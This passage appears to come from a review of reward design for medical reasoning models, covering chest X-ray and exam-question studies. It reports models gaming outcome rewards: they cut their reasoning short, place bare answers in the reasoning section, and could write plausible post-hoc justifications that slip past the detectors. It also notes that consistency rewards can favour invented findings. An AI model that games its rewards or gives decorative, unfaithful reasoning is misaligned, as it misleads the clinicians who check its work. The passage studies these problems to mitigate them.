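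Outcome rewards can weaken the connection in another way. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, rewarded a model for listing the right abnormalities. It soon learned to cut its reasoning short once the list was correct, leaving out normal observations about the airways and bones. The team added a penalty for responses of fewer than 400 tokens:

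length penalty = (length − 400) ÷ 400

A response of 200 tokens therefore loses 0.5. The penalty encourages a full description of the film, which a radiologist may want. But the model could apparently already produce the list without that description, so the extra text may have little influence on the answer.

### Penalties for skipping the reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to prevent two kinds of reward hacking on medical exam questions. Sometimes a model put only its answer in the section reserved for reasoning. For a man with itchy eyes, it simply wrote that ketotifen eye drops were the most appropriate treatment. At other times, it put its reasoning outside that section. The new reward was

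reward = correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × format penalty

The correctness score is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both the answer and the format are wrong. The answer penalty applies when the reasoning section is close in meaning to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The format penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

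The team trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two benchmarks. The training data did not include MMLU-Pro.

| Model and test | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Hacking without penalties | Hacking with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MedQA | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Pro health | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
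| Llama, MedQA | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro health | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |

Hacking fell in three of the four comparisons, and Qwen's improvement was large. Llama did slightly worse on MMLU-Pro, though with 200 questions this could be chance.

The hacking rate comes from the same detectors as the penalties, so a model could lower it just by avoiding the stock phrases. In another test with several detector settings, violations fell from 13 to 2 per cent, and nearly all of them involved misplaced text. Bare answers accounted for 1 per cent or less even without the penalties, so in that test the penalties mainly changed where the model put its reasoning. A model that chose ketotifen immediately and then wrote a plausible justification in the right section could avoid both penalties.

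### Rewarding faithfulness by rule

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, set out to reward accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness together, without human labels. Their model writes an analysis, divided into an intuitive part and an analytical part, and then a conclusion. The reward is

reward = 10 × correct answer + structure + 0.5 × consistency

A response gets 1 point for structure if it has the required sections, and another 0.5 if its conclusion refers back to the analysis. The consistency score is the share of useful tokens, which discourages the model from drifting into other languages. The maximum total score is 12.

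The 0.5 for referring back comes closest to testing whether the answer relied on an earlier step, but it only compares two pieces of text. A model that wrote "Given the opacity noted above, she has pneumonia" would receive the 0.5 even if it had chosen pneumonia because of her age.

Starting from the same fine-tuned model, training with the new reward gave higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO, at 53.1 against 51.1 per cent on MedQA and 58.1 against 48.9 per cent on MedMCQA, another exam benchmark. The paper's faithfulness score rose from 11.1 to 13.0 on MedQA but fell from 12.1 to 10.7 on the harder MedXpertQA. For this score, a model judge counts the accurate claims that are relevant to the case, so it measures whether the claims are correct rather than whether the answer relied on them, and it favours longer responses. Ordinary GRPO shortened the responses more than the new reward did, which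 may explain some of the difference on MedQA.

### Penalties for contradicting the narrative

An outcome reward is the same whether the reasoning supports the answer or contradicts it, as *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) points out in a study outside medicine. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Findings with Diagnosis*, addressed this problem in chest radiograph reports. Their model describes the X-ray in a narrative, then fills in a list of 14 disease labels. CheXbert extracts labels from the narrative, and a program compares them with the list. Each label scores 2 if it is positive in both, 1 if it is negative in both, −0.3 if the two disagree, and 0.5 if it is uncertain. The consistency reward is the average of these scores.

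If the model's narrative describes only the woman's opacity and its list includes only lung opacity, the consistency reward is (2 + 13) ÷ 14 = 1.07. Leaving the opacity off the list lowers it to (13 − 0.3) ÷ 14 = 0.91. But if the model also adds an invented pneumothorax to both the narrative and the list, the consistency reward rises to (4 + 12) ÷ 14 = 1.14. Other parts of the total reward would penalise the invented finding, because they compare the narrative and the list with the radiologist's labels.

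Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *MedAD-R1* that such rewards can favour consistent but hallucinated explanations. They give a model judge the image as well as the text, and count its scores only when the answer is right. This should discourage invented findings, but the judge still checks only whether the image, the reasoning and the answer agree.

To test whether the model that Zhao and colleagues trained relies on its narrative, someone could change "opacity in the right lower lobe" to "clear lungs" in the narrative and have the model write the list again. If lung opacity stayed on the list, the model probably got it from the image rather than from the narrative. *X-Ragent* (2026) reports a broader test on a chest X-ray system that uses measurement and image-analysis tools. Disabling all the tools lowered accuracy from 71.7 to 67.4 per cent, so some answers depended on them,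 but the test doesn't show which written steps mattered.

Developers could also train models to rely on their written reasoning steps. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) mentions FRODO, a framework that treats faithfulness as a question of cause and effect and trains models whose reasoning supports their answers. The steps would still have to be correct, because a model that relies on its steps will also rely on false ones.

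### Whether checked steps help a clinician anyway

A doctor may not care how the model reached its answer. If the model writes that the woman's urea is 9 mmol/L and her CURB-65 score is 2, her doctor can confirm both and treat her as a moderate-risk patient. If it wrongly gives her a point for her breathing rate, the doctor can correct the score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that even decorative reasoning, which doesn't shape the answer, can be useful in this way.

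This works when the doctor can check the steps independently and they are enough to support the conclusion, but it fails when the model leaves out evidence against its answer. A model that had settled on pneumonia might mention the fever and the opacity but omit six months of weight loss. Every step would pass, and nothing in the text would suggest cancer. Checked steps also don't reliably predict what the model will recommend for other patients. A doctor who reads the model's correct sentence about the penicillin allergy might trust it with someone who is allergic to the drug it always recommends.

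Some evidence suggests that radiologists find written reasoning useful. Myronenko and colleagues had two radiologists read 10 films without help, then with the model's list of abnormalities, and finally with its full reasoning and a draft report. On abnormal films, the average time fell from about 5.5 minutes without help to 2.5 minutes in the final reading. The model pointed out a displaced windpipe that one reader had missed, and a reader noticed that the model had reported a tube by mistake. But by the final reading the radiologists had already seen each film twice, and they could copy the draft report. The study measured time and opinions rather than how many errors the radiologists caught. A better test would plant errors in the model's output and count how many doctors find with and without the reasoning.

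Patients may find it harder to use the reasoning in this way. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.
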